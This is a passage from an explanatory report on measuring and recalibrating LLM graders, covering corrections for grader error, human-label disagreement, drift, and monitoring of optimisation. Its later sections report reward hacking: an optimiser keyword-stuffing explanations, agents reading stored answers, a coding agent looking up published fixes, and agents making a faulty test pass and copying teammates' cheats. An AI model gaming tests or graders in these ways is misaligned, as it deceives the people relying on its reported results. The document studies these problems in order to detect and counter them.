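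θ = (0.90 + 0.25 − 1) ÷ (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.15 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 71%

The result is very sensitive to the TNR:

| TNR | Corrected pass rate |
|---|---|
| 15% | 45% |
| 20% | 63% |
| 25% | 71% |
| 30% | 77% |
| 35% | 81% |

If 7.5% of outputs are bad, labelling 960 random outputs would let the team estimate the grader's true negative rate (TNR) only to within 10 points. After a week's work, the team would know only that the TNR was probably between 45% and 81%.

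A lenient grader overrates a producer only when the true rate θ is below (1 − TNR) ÷ (2 − TPR − TNR), which is about 95% for this grader. At that level, the raw and true rates are equal. Above it, the grader slightly underrates the producer because false alarms outnumber false passes.

Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that allows for three kinds of sampling error: in the pass rate, in the TNR and in the TPR. Suppose that the grader marks n outputs, and that people have labelled b bad and g good outputs to measure its error rates. Before some small adjustments, the standard error of θ is

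√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/b + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/g ] ÷ (TPR + TNR − 1)

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of θ. With 1,000 graded outputs and 100 labels of each kind, the example's interval runs from about 52% to 91%. The adjustments, which include adding an imaginary success and failure to the counts behind each error rate, move it to about 54–95%. Having the grader mark a million outputs instead of 1,000 would only narrow the margin from about 20 points to 17, since most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

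In simulations of a grader with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%, the interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whereas an interval that ignored the grader's mistakes almost never did. Lee and colleagues also give a case in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. This is not a general rule, because the corrected rate in that case is zero and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. If the same grader passed 50% of the work instead of 30%, 200 labels would give an interval about 21 points wide.

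The width of the interval also depends on the mix of labels. In the example with a 90% pass rate, the interval is narrowest when people label nearly equal numbers of good and bad outputs. The team can't know which outputs are bad before people label them, so it again needs a warning sign to find enough bad ones.

### Why arithmetic can't rescue a weak grader

The formula for the corrected rate divides by Youden's J, which is TPR + TNR − 1. Dividing by a J of 0.21 multiplies every sampling error by almost five. If J is zero, the grader passes good and bad work equally often, so its pass rate contains no information about quality and the formula is undefined. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) therefore excludes this case from its proof that the estimate is reliable in large samples. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the interval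 can become much wider well before J reaches zero.

A team with human labels can estimate the share of good outputs without the grader, by counting them in the labeled sample. If 71% of outputs are good, the team can estimate that share to within about 6 points from 200 random labels. If it instead uses the 200 labels to measure the lenient grader's error rates, then corrects the grader's verdicts on an unlimited number of outputs, the margin is about 19 points. The team would need nine times as many labels to match the simple count.

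Lee and colleagues calculated that when a grader's TPR and TNR are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to be more precise than simple counting, even in the most favourable case, when half the work is good. With both at 90%, the correction is more precise only when between 17% and 83% of the work is good. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot responses, was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

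When Claude Opus 4.8 graded computer-use runs, the value of correction depended heavily on the task. On the full set, where its TPR was 91.1% and its TNR was 88.9%, 100 labels used for correction would be about as informative as 170 counted directly. On the hard runs, where both rates were about 70%, correction would need more than six times as many labels as direct counting to be equally informative.

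A team doesn't have to choose between the two methods. PPI++, a statistical technique described in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, starts with the simple count and adjusts it:

estimate = share of labelled outputs that are good + λ × (pass rate on the other outputs − pass rate on labelled outputs)

If, by chance, the grader passes a larger share of the labelled sample than usual, the sample is probably a little better than average, so the formula lowers the estimate. The number λ sets the size of the adjustment. Setting λ to zero leaves the simple count, so a well-chosen λ shouldn't make the estimate worse. With the lenient grader, the best λ is about 0.48, and 200 labels become as informative as about 220. With Claude Opus 4.8's rates on the full set of computer-use runs, 200 labels become as informative as about 540.

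If a grader reports no failures, no formula can recover the ones it missed. In the batch of coffee orders that Zhang and colleagues studied, the automatic grader reported no defects, but human reviewers confirmed 23. With zero reported defects, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives an estimate of zero, or a negative number if the grader ever raises false alarms.

Even an accurate correction applies only to the overall pass rate. In the example with a 90% pass rate, about 286 of 1,000 outputs would be bad, and the grader would have passed 214 of them. The team would know that roughly a quarter of the 900 passed outputs were bad, but not which ones. That may be enough to compare two models or report a benchmark score. But an agent can't use it to check whether its current job is finished, and it can't stop a training process from rewarding a particular bad response.

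### Using one set of labels for several producers

To avoid labelling the output of every new model, Jain and colleagues use a regression that applies the pass-rate equation to every pair of producer and grader at once. With 14 of each, there are 196 observed pass rates and 42 unknowns: a quality score for each producer, and a TPR and TNR for each grader.

The pass rates alone can't determine how good the producers are or how lenient the graders are, even though there seem to be more than enough data. If every producer were worse than assumed and every grader more lenient, the pass rates could be the same. The regression therefore also penalises estimates that conflict with human labels for some of the producers. It gives errors in the TNR ten times the weight of errors in the TPR. Jain and colleagues chose this weighting by trying different weights and keeping the best.

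They tested the method on the six producers with human labels, using some for calibration and predicting the quality of the others.

| Method | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single grader | 17.6 |
| Majority vote, after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 |
| Four-vote veto, after repairing missing verdicts | 2.8 |
| Regression, no labelled producers | 15.8 |
| Regression, five labelled producers | 1.2 |

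With one labelled producer, the regression roughly matched the veto. With five, its error was 1.2 points, less than half the veto's figure, but this comparison favours the regression because the veto's figure is the largest of six errors. Calibrating on five producers leaves only one to predict, so the regression's "largest" error is the error for that producer, averaged over the six possible choices.

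The six producers were also very similar. Humans rated between 92.8% and 93.5% of the comments from four of them as valid. Ignoring the graders and guessing that each producer matched the average of the other five would have given an average error of 2.3 points. The regression improves on that guess, but by much less than the drop from 15.8 to 1.2 suggests.

The method assumes that each grader has the same TPR and TNR for every producer. Self-preference would break this assumption, and so would graders' tendency to miss more of a stronger model's mistakes, which Zhou and colleagues found. Suppose a team measures a TNR of 25% on older models, then grades a new model that gets 95% of its work right and whose subtler mistakes lower the TNR to 15%. The grader passes 95.5% of the new model's work, and the correction raises this to 97.4%. The team would believe that 2.6% of the work was bad when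 5% was.

Other corrections make different assumptions. In the first worked example, 92.5% of one producer's work is good and the grader passes 94.4% of it, while 60% of the other's is good and the grader passes 87.6%. A team that has labels only for the better producer might notice that the grader overstates that producer's quality by 1.9 points and subtract 1.9 points from the other's pass rate, which is PPI++ with λ set to 1. It would report 85.7% for a producer whose true rate is 60%, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula gives exactly 60%. Lee and colleagues prefer that formula because it remains accurate when the share of good work changes, provided the grader's error rates stay the same. PPI++ doesn't need the error rates to be the same for every producer, but it needs fresh labels for each one.

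### Six attempts to improve a grader

Wahi also tried using human calibration to change the grader itself. The grader rated 54 directories of code from 1 to 5, and after each change Wahi compared its ratings with reference scores. The average error below is how many points a rating typically differed from the reference score.

| Round | Change | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
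| 1 | Original instructions | 46.3% (25 of 54) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 44.4% (24) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limit for memory leaks in server code | 46.3% (25) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 44.4% (24) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limit for uncancelled subscriptions | 42.6% (23) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% (28) | 0.57 |

The four changes to the rubric did not improve exact agreement. In the last round, Wahi kept the rubric the same and only changed the order of the grader's answer, putting the reasons before the score instead of after it. A language model writes its answer in order, so reasons that come after the score can't influence it and may only justify it. Wahi points out that a model can fail to follow an instruction to be strict, but can't write the score before the reasons if the format puts the reasons first.

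The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Agreement rose by only five directories from the previous round and three from the original instructions. With 54 directories, an agreement of 51.9% has a margin of error of about 13 points. Asking for reasoning first also doesn't help every grader. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) found in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that it lowered performance in 45% of cases.

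Wahi also reports that a prompt tuned on 15 directories agreed with 80% of the human labels for those directories, but with only 51.9% of the labels for all 54. If the 54 included those 15, the prompt matched 12 of them and only 16 of the other 39 (41%). Fitting the prompt to a small sample probably explains much of the drop, but the source of the labels also changed. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a language model scored the other 39 after being tuned until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. The improvement in the last round may therefore partly reflect closer agreement with that model rather than with people.

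Dev and colleagues also found that elaborate tuning seldom helped. They compared a plain prompt containing the rubric with four more complex methods on essays, biology answers, records of an agent ordering DNA, and responses to harmful requests. The plain prompt was the most reliable. One of the complex methods automatically searched for better wording, using test responses that one model had written and another had scored. The resulting prompts often fitted the quirks of these artificial examples and did worse on real ones.

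### Why results from another task don't transfer

Norman and colleagues show that choosing a grader because it did well on a public benchmark is a risky substitute for labelling. On the questions from 2023, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 performed almost identically, agreeing with people 84.1% and 84.8% of the time, with kappas of 0.47 and 0.49. But on JudgeBench's objective questions, Claude was far ahead by the figures given earlier, and Llama fell from fifth place among the 21 graders to twentieth.

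On the 2023 questions, which are about which answer people prefer, all 21 graders had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51. That narrow range makes it hard to tell which grader is better. On JudgeBench, kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Norman and colleagues recommend reporting a chance-corrected figure and testing every grader on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers. That would help a team shortlist graders, but the team would still have to measure TPR and TNR on its own task.

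Running the grader repeatedly isn't a substitute for human labels either, because it can make the same mistake each time. Qwen 3 8B almost always gave the same verdict when it judged the same pair again, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. But when the researchers showed it each pair of answers in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased grader. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning for seven models in these tests, so those models might do better in normal use.

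### When the labellers disagree

So far, this section has treated human labels as correct, but people make mistakes, and these distort the measurements most when bad work is rare. Suppose that 75 of 1,000 outputs are bad, and that a good grader has a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 90%. The labellers recognise every bad output but wrongly reject 5% of the good ones, which adds 46 good outputs to the 75 bad. The grader rejects about 68 of the truly bad outputs and 2 of the mislabelled ones. Its measured TNR is therefore 70 ÷ 121, or about 58%, and the team might discard a good grader. The measured TNR can also be too high. If people and the grader overlook the same subtle faults, those outputs count as good work that the grader rightly passed.

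Having several people label each output and discuss their disagreements reduces such errors. On some tasks, though, careful people still disagree, and there may be no single right answer. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask whether a grader represents the group at least as well as one of its members does. Their alternative annotator test needs at least three people and typically 50 to 100 items:

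1. Leave out one labeller.
2. For each item, compare how closely the grader and that labeller each match the remaining people.
3. Count how often the grader does at least as well as the labeller, and how often the labeller does at least as well as the grader. A tie counts for both.
4. Test whether the grader's share is significantly higher than the labeller's share minus an allowance, which reflects the lower cost of using a model. The suggested allowance is 10 points for crowd workers, 15 for trained labellers and 20 for experts.
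5. Repeat this for every labeller, with a correction for running several tests. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The choice of allowance can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 items the grader does better than one labeller on 12, does worse on 15 and ties on 73. Counting ties for both, the grader's share is 85% and the labeller's is 88%. With an allowance of 20 points, the grader wins clearly, but with 10 points it loses because the evidence isn't strong enough.

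Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of human labels. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Even within one task, rating pictures of skin lesions, the models passed on features involving colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. Adding four worked examples to the prompt helped nearly all the models.

When bad work is rare, the basic test can miss a grader's leniency toward it. Suppose that 7.5% of outputs are bad, and that three labellers are each right 95% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A grader that passes everything unread would do worse than a given labeller on about 6% of items, which are most of the bad ones, and better on about 4%, where the labeller wrongly rejected good work. The two-point gap is well within even the smallest allowance, so with 100 items this grader would probably pass the test.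 Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, which a team checking for false passes should use.

A successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), avoids this weakness by measuring agreement beyond chance. It repeatedly draws a sample of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the grader's verdict. The grader passes only if the results show, with 95% confidence, that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%. In the example above, replacing one person with the grader that approves everything would lower agreement from about 0.54 to 0.24, so that grader would fail. The method also works when different people label different items, as often happens with crowd workers.

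Omar and colleagues ran the test with 18 models on 20 sets of labels. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, models passed in 35.3% of 201 combinations. Using the best prompt for each model raises the figure to 47.3%, but this is probably too optimistic because it means choosing the prompt after seeing the results. About 100 items were often enough. The test itself could be checked on one set of images that had independently established answers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

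Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on how well people agreed. Every model passed when judging opinions in restaurant reviews. None passed on a set of texts about loneliness, although agreement between people was very high there, at 0.90. Replacing one person with even the best model lowered agreement to 0.61.

A grader that passes these tests can stand in for a typical labeller, but it doesn't necessarily have a high TNR. If typical labellers overlook most faults, a grader that overlooks them too can pass. A pass means even less when people hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Several of their sets of preferences fell below that, including one in which people chose the better of two computer-generated voices and agreed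 no more often than by chance.

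## Repeating the human check as models change and learn to satisfy the grader

Suppose the energy company has improved its grader, which now has a TPR and a TNR of 90% against a new set of human labels. Those rates describe one grader marking one producer's answers to one mix of questions, by the criteria people had in mind at the time. Any of these can change within weeks. The rates also become misleading if someone trains or prompts the producer to score well, because the producer may learn to satisfy the grader without improving its answers.

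### Why a calibration expires

A company that uses a grader through another firm's service may not know when the model behind it changes. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated an unannounced change by scoring about 1,500 responses from AI assistants with gemini-3.1-pro, then again with gemini-3.5-flash. On a scale from 0 to 1, the second model's average scores were 0.02 to 0.07 higher for four of the five qualities scored. When Li kept the original model and only told it to be stricter, four of the five averages fell by 0.04 to 0.15. Either change would move many borderline responses across a pass mark.

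The work being graded can also change. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) studied a grader that scored conversations with a shopping chatbot from 1 to 5, while an optimiser repeatedly rewrote the grader's prompt to match human scores. They arranged the conversations so that the typical human score changed abruptly after the 214th. Before the change, one optimised prompt had a typical error 58% smaller than the original prompt's. Just after the change, its error was 12% larger than the original's, apparently because it had adapted to the old mix of conversations. Its error became smaller than the original's again only after further updates.

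People's criteria change too. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira, 2024) called this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them decide on those criteria. Some criteria seem to depend on the outputs people have seen, so nobody could have written them all in advance.

Netflix had the same experience with a grader that checks short explanations of why a viewer might like a film or series. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) report that weekly human reviews kept finding problems the criteria didn't cover. Some explanations compared two stand-up specials that shared descriptive tags but came from very different cultures. Others met every required criterion but were still confusing. The grader's agreement with people may not fall in such cases, because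 the people were applying the same incomplete criteria. Netflix's experts revised the guidelines that both the human raters and the graders follow.

### When an optimiser learns the grader's habits

In the systems Wahi describes, an optimiser rewrites an agent's instructions, runs the agent on test cases and keeps the changes that raise its score. On one contract-review task, a grader compared the agent's explanations with a human reviewer's and weighted certain terms heavily. The optimiser changed the instructions so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of those terms. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding faulty clauses.

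In an ordinary test, a wrong label only lowers the agent's score by one mark. But a wrong label led Wahi's optimiser to delete correct tax rules, which made the agent worse on every later contract.

Faults in the software around a grader can also mislead an optimiser. In an early prototype, an optimiser meant to bring a code grader's scores closer to human scores replaced the grader's entire rubric with a placeholder. The grader's answers then contained no scores, so the software recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. This reduced the average error against the human scores slightly, from 0.96 points to 0.92, so the system selected the placeholder rubric. In other early runs, agents could reach stored answers to the tests. They scored 100% on all six affected sets of cases, but between 35% and 89% after Wahi removed that access.

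The correction for a grader's mistakes can make this kind of error worse. Suppose that 60% of the energy company's answers are good. With a TPR and TNR of 90%, the grader passes 58% of them, and the correction recovers the true 60%. The company then optimises the producer against the grader. The answers don't improve, but the bad ones now resemble what the grader likes, and its TNR falls to 50%. The grader passes 74% of the answers, and with the old error rates the corrected figure is

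θ = (0.74 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 80%

The company would report an improvement of 20 points when nothing had improved. The uncorrected pass rate would have been closer to the truth.

### Checks that overrule the grader

Wahi's later system still has a language model grade each proposed change to an agent's instructions, but an ordinary program can overrule the model's approval. The program rejects any change that makes too many edits, adds too many examples, tells the agent to open files or run commands, or breaks the required output format. If a change passes these checks and the grader approves it, the system applies it, reruns the tests, and undoes it if the pass rate falls.

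Wahi logged 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds of optimisation:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The change told the agent to use tools | 3 |
| The change added too many examples | 2 |
| The change replaced a rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| An agent passed a case that no honest agent could pass | 1 |

The grader had approved all six changes in the first row, including one that cut an agent's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. It read only the proposed wording, which doesn't show how an agent will behave when following it.

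The log is weaker evidence that the automatic checks work. It includes the placeholder incident, and Wahi says elsewhere that only a human audit caught it. The optimiser's instructions allowed three new examples per round while the program allowed one, so the two rejections for extra examples may reflect that mismatch. The log also can't show how many harmful changes got through.

Another safeguard is to hold back some test cases from the optimiser. In Wahi's largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases used for optimisation and by 10.5 on the 19 held back, so the agent had not merely memorised the first group. Most of the other held-out groups had only four to eight cases, too few to draw firm conclusions from.

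Held-out cases are good at exposing memorisation, but they may not expose an agent that has learned to satisfy the grader. If the same grader marks both the held-out cases and those used in development, a passage full of terms the grader scores highly will raise the pass rate on both. Only labels that don't depend on the grader would show that the agent was no better at finding faults.

The remaining safeguard came from a mistake in one test case, which required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious contract violation. No honest agent would do that, so the agents that passed must have seen the expected answer. Wahi now recommends planting such a case in every set and investigating any perfect score. This detects leaked answers, however they leaked, but not the use of favoured vocabulary. An agent that recognised the planted case could also fail it on purpose, though Wahi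 has not seen this happen.

None of these checks adds much to the number of tokens used. In one round on the 100-case set, the models used about 15,000 tokens to propose and grade a change, and about 45 million to run the tests.

### Revising the grader as the producer improves

Training puts more pressure on a grader than rewriting prompts does, because it changes the producer itself. In *The Verification Horizon*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) argue that no fixed method of checking work stays reliable as the producer improves. Tests and rubrics capture only part of what people want, and training rewards the producer for exploiting what those checks leave out. Developers therefore have to keep revising the checks as the producer changes.

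The Qwen researchers trained a coding agent to repair software, rewarding it for passing tests. Some of its successes came from shortcuts, such as looking up the published repair. They then trained the agent with a monitor, which compared the record of each attempt with a list of suspicious behaviours and reduced the reward when it found one. After each stretch of training, an LLM reviewer checked recent attempts for new tricks, and the researchers added recurring ones to the list.

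| Average over three benchmarks | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without suspicious behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Someone who saw only the last row would choose the agent trained without the monitor, which solved far fewer problems honestly.

The 0.6% may be too low, because these figures come from the same monitor that reduced the reward. If the agent had learned a trick that wasn't on the monitor's list, attempts using it would count as honest. The researchers also didn't compare their monitor with one whose list stayed the same during training, so the results are stronger evidence for monitoring than for continually revising the list.

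Their work on web pages offers some further support. When a grader judged pages from the code and screenshots, the producer learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its scores. A grader that operated the page in a browser didn't reward the extra length. The researchers also warn that a grader calibrated on weak producers may be unable to distinguish between the outputs of strong ones. They didn't test this, but it fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that graders miss more of a stronger model's mistakes.

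### When agents see one another's accepted work

Agents can learn what a grader accepts without training, by reading one another's results. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code to suit particular test inputs, and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

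When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The whole study covered 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, most of them running a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not prevent it. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw those cheats in the record also cheated.

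It isn't clear how much of that 34% came from seeing the rejected cheat. With an empty record, 44% of agents working alone cheated when they had been told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, while 6% of agents in teams who hadn't been told this cheated. The right baseline for the 34% depends on what the 172 agents had been told. The audit experiment is better evidence because it changed only what was written in the record about the same cheat.

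Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copied cheats. An accepted cheat may look like permission, and agents often gave the acceptance as their reason for copying. Agents could also see a method that worked in the record, even when it was labelled "rejected". Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading.

Warnings worked best before the grader had accepted anything. After an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends running hidden tests before labeling any work as accepted.

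The effect varied by model and by problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels, cheating reached 30% of agents on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents that worked on another problem cheated. All the tasks were designed so that only cheating could pass the visible tests, which must make cheating more tempting than it is in ordinary work.

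### Separating a changed grader from changed work

If the energy company's pass rate drops, either the answers have become worse or the grader has become stricter. Li tells these apart by keeping a reference set of items that people have already labelled and having the grader re-score them regularly. A change in the producer can't affect these items, so if their scores shift, the grader's model, prompt or settings must have changed.

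A small reference set can't reliably detect small shifts in grading. Li simulated streams of 1,200 items in which gemini-3.5-flash replaced the original grader after the first 300. With 50 reference items and one re-scoring for every 20 new items, Li's method detected the change in 7% of runs. With 200 reference items and one re-scoring for every five new items, it detected the change in all runs on the assistant responses and in 83% of runs on a set of summaries, typically about 500 items after the replacement.

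Checking more often also raises the chance of a false alarm. A standard test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has that chance every time someone runs it, so over 20 independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Li reran such a test after every re-scoring on streams in which nothing had changed, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams of responses and 67% of the streams of summaries.

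Li's method works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and, at each re-scoring, bets that the grader has shifted in a particular direction. If the grader hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often anyone checks. Five qualities and two directions make ten series of bets, so to keep the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 10%, each series must reach 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 before it raises the alarm. In Li's tests, 2 of 60 unchanged streams raised a false alarm for each kind of text.

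A stable reference set can't show that a grader still works on current outputs, because a new producer may make mistakes that no item in the set contains. The company also needs fresh labels, and it can compare the two:

| Agreement with people on the reference set | Agreement with people on recent work | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | No important change |
| Falls | Falls | The grader has changed |
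| Steady | Falls | The producer, the tasks or people's criteria have changed |
| Falls | Steady | The grader has changed in ways that don't affect current work |

The company can check whether people's criteria have changed by asking them to relabel some of the reference items without seeing their earlier labels. If the new labels differ systematically from the old ones, the whole set needs relabelling, because a grader that follows the new criteria will be marked wrong against the old labels.

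### How often to repeat the check

No study seems to have compared different frequencies of human checks, such as weekly and monthly, in normal use. Kleinkop and colleagues come closest, with a comparison of two ways to time updates to the grader's prompt. One followed a fixed schedule, with updates after 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417 conversations. The other triggered an update when the average error over the last 20 or 50 conversations crossed a threshold. Seven of the eight triggered versions did at least as well as the fixed schedule. The best triggered version had a typical error of 0.47 points, compared with 0.53 for the same method on the fixed schedule.

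This is weak evidence for triggers. Each result comes from only three streams of 500 conversations, and the most responsive versions also updated the prompt more often. The fixed schedule had no update until 51 conversations after the researchers' artificial change. Most importantly, the system immediately received a human score for every conversation, and a company with those scores wouldn't need a grader.

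Kong and colleagues describe how Netflix checks its grader against human raters every week. At least three people rate each explanation in a sample of about 300. The sample includes explanations the grader passed at once, passed after revision and rejected, with extra weight on new titles. An alert goes off if the grader scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater on measures that include the true negative rate (TNR). No alert went off during a five-week trial, so the trial didn't test whether the system would respond well to real drift.

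The rule allows for weeks when the items are hard, but it can also excuse a lenient grader. If three raters catch 90%, 80% and 70% of the bad explanations, their average is 80% and the standard deviation is 10 points, so a grader that caught only 60% would not set off an alert. A team worried about false passes could add a minimum true negative rate (TNR).

The number of bad outputs in each check limits how quickly any schedule can reveal a problem. If a grader's TNR is about 80% and each check includes 50 bad outputs, two successive measurements would have to differ by about 16 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Checking twice as often with half as many labels would make each result noisier, though the team could still combine the results.

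### Keeping the grader's verdict out of sight

Having people confirm or correct the grader's verdicts may seem to take less effort than having them label the work from scratch. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested a similar shortcut with 410 people who sorted excerpts from community conversations by theme. Some of them saw labels that a language model had suggested.

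The model's suggestions didn't save time. In the main set, people took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, although an extra question about the suggestions may explain the difference. People who saw suggestions generally felt more confident, and they adopted many of the model's labels. When Schroeder and colleagues used the resulting labels to evaluate the model, its measured performance rose significantly.

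The themes were partly a matter of opinion, so the experiment doesn't show that the labels became less accurate. But if a company's reviewers see the grader's verdicts, the company could conclude that its grader is improving when the reviewers are only deferring to it more.

Graders can defer to earlier verdicts too. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim about an earlier check could change a grader's verdict even when the grader could inspect the evidence. Suppressing the influence of such claims could also remove helpful corrections, so telling graders to ignore earlier information in general has a drawback. When a grader re-scores a reference set, the simplest solution is to leave the old verdicts and labels out of its prompt.

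### A routine for recalibration

For the energy company, a reasonable routine might look like this:

1. Keep about 200 labelled answers as a reference set, with roughly equal numbers of good and bad ones, and don't use them to tune the grader or the producer. Have the grader re-score them every week and after any known change to its model or prompt.
2. Each month, have people label about 400 recent answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. Choose some at random and some because customers wrote in again, and weight the results accordingly.
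3. Check early if the company adopts a new producer or grader, if the pass rate rises suddenly, or if the grader increasingly disagrees with customers or with another grader.
4. Test any revised grader on labels that played no part in the revision, and keep the old version in case the new one is worse.

These intervals are based on judgement, because there is so little evidence on how often to repeat the human check. A company should repeat it more often if it changes its models frequently or if its bad answers could do serious harm.

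A sudden rise in the pass rate should be investigated, because the answers may have improved or the producer may have learned which answers the grader passes. People can check by labeling a mixed sample of answers from before and after the rise, without knowing which are which. If they see no improvement, the grader's error rates have probably changed, and the company should stop using the old correction.

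The last step matters because a sensible revision can make a grader worse. The Qwen researchers revised the prompt of an agent that graded complete software projects. Over the first four versions, the agent's success rate at picking the best of several attempts rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. A fifth version with more detailed rules lowered it to 59.6%.

Human labels are the main expense. Jain and colleagues' estimate implies 2.4 minutes per comment, so one person would need about 16 hours to label 400 answers. At that rate, Netflix's 300 explanations with three raters each would take 36 hours a week, though a single sentence is probably quicker to judge than feedback on a program. The energy company could label 100 answers a week instead of 400 at the end of the month. The total cost and the month's combined estimate would be about the same, but people would see new kinds of failure sooner.
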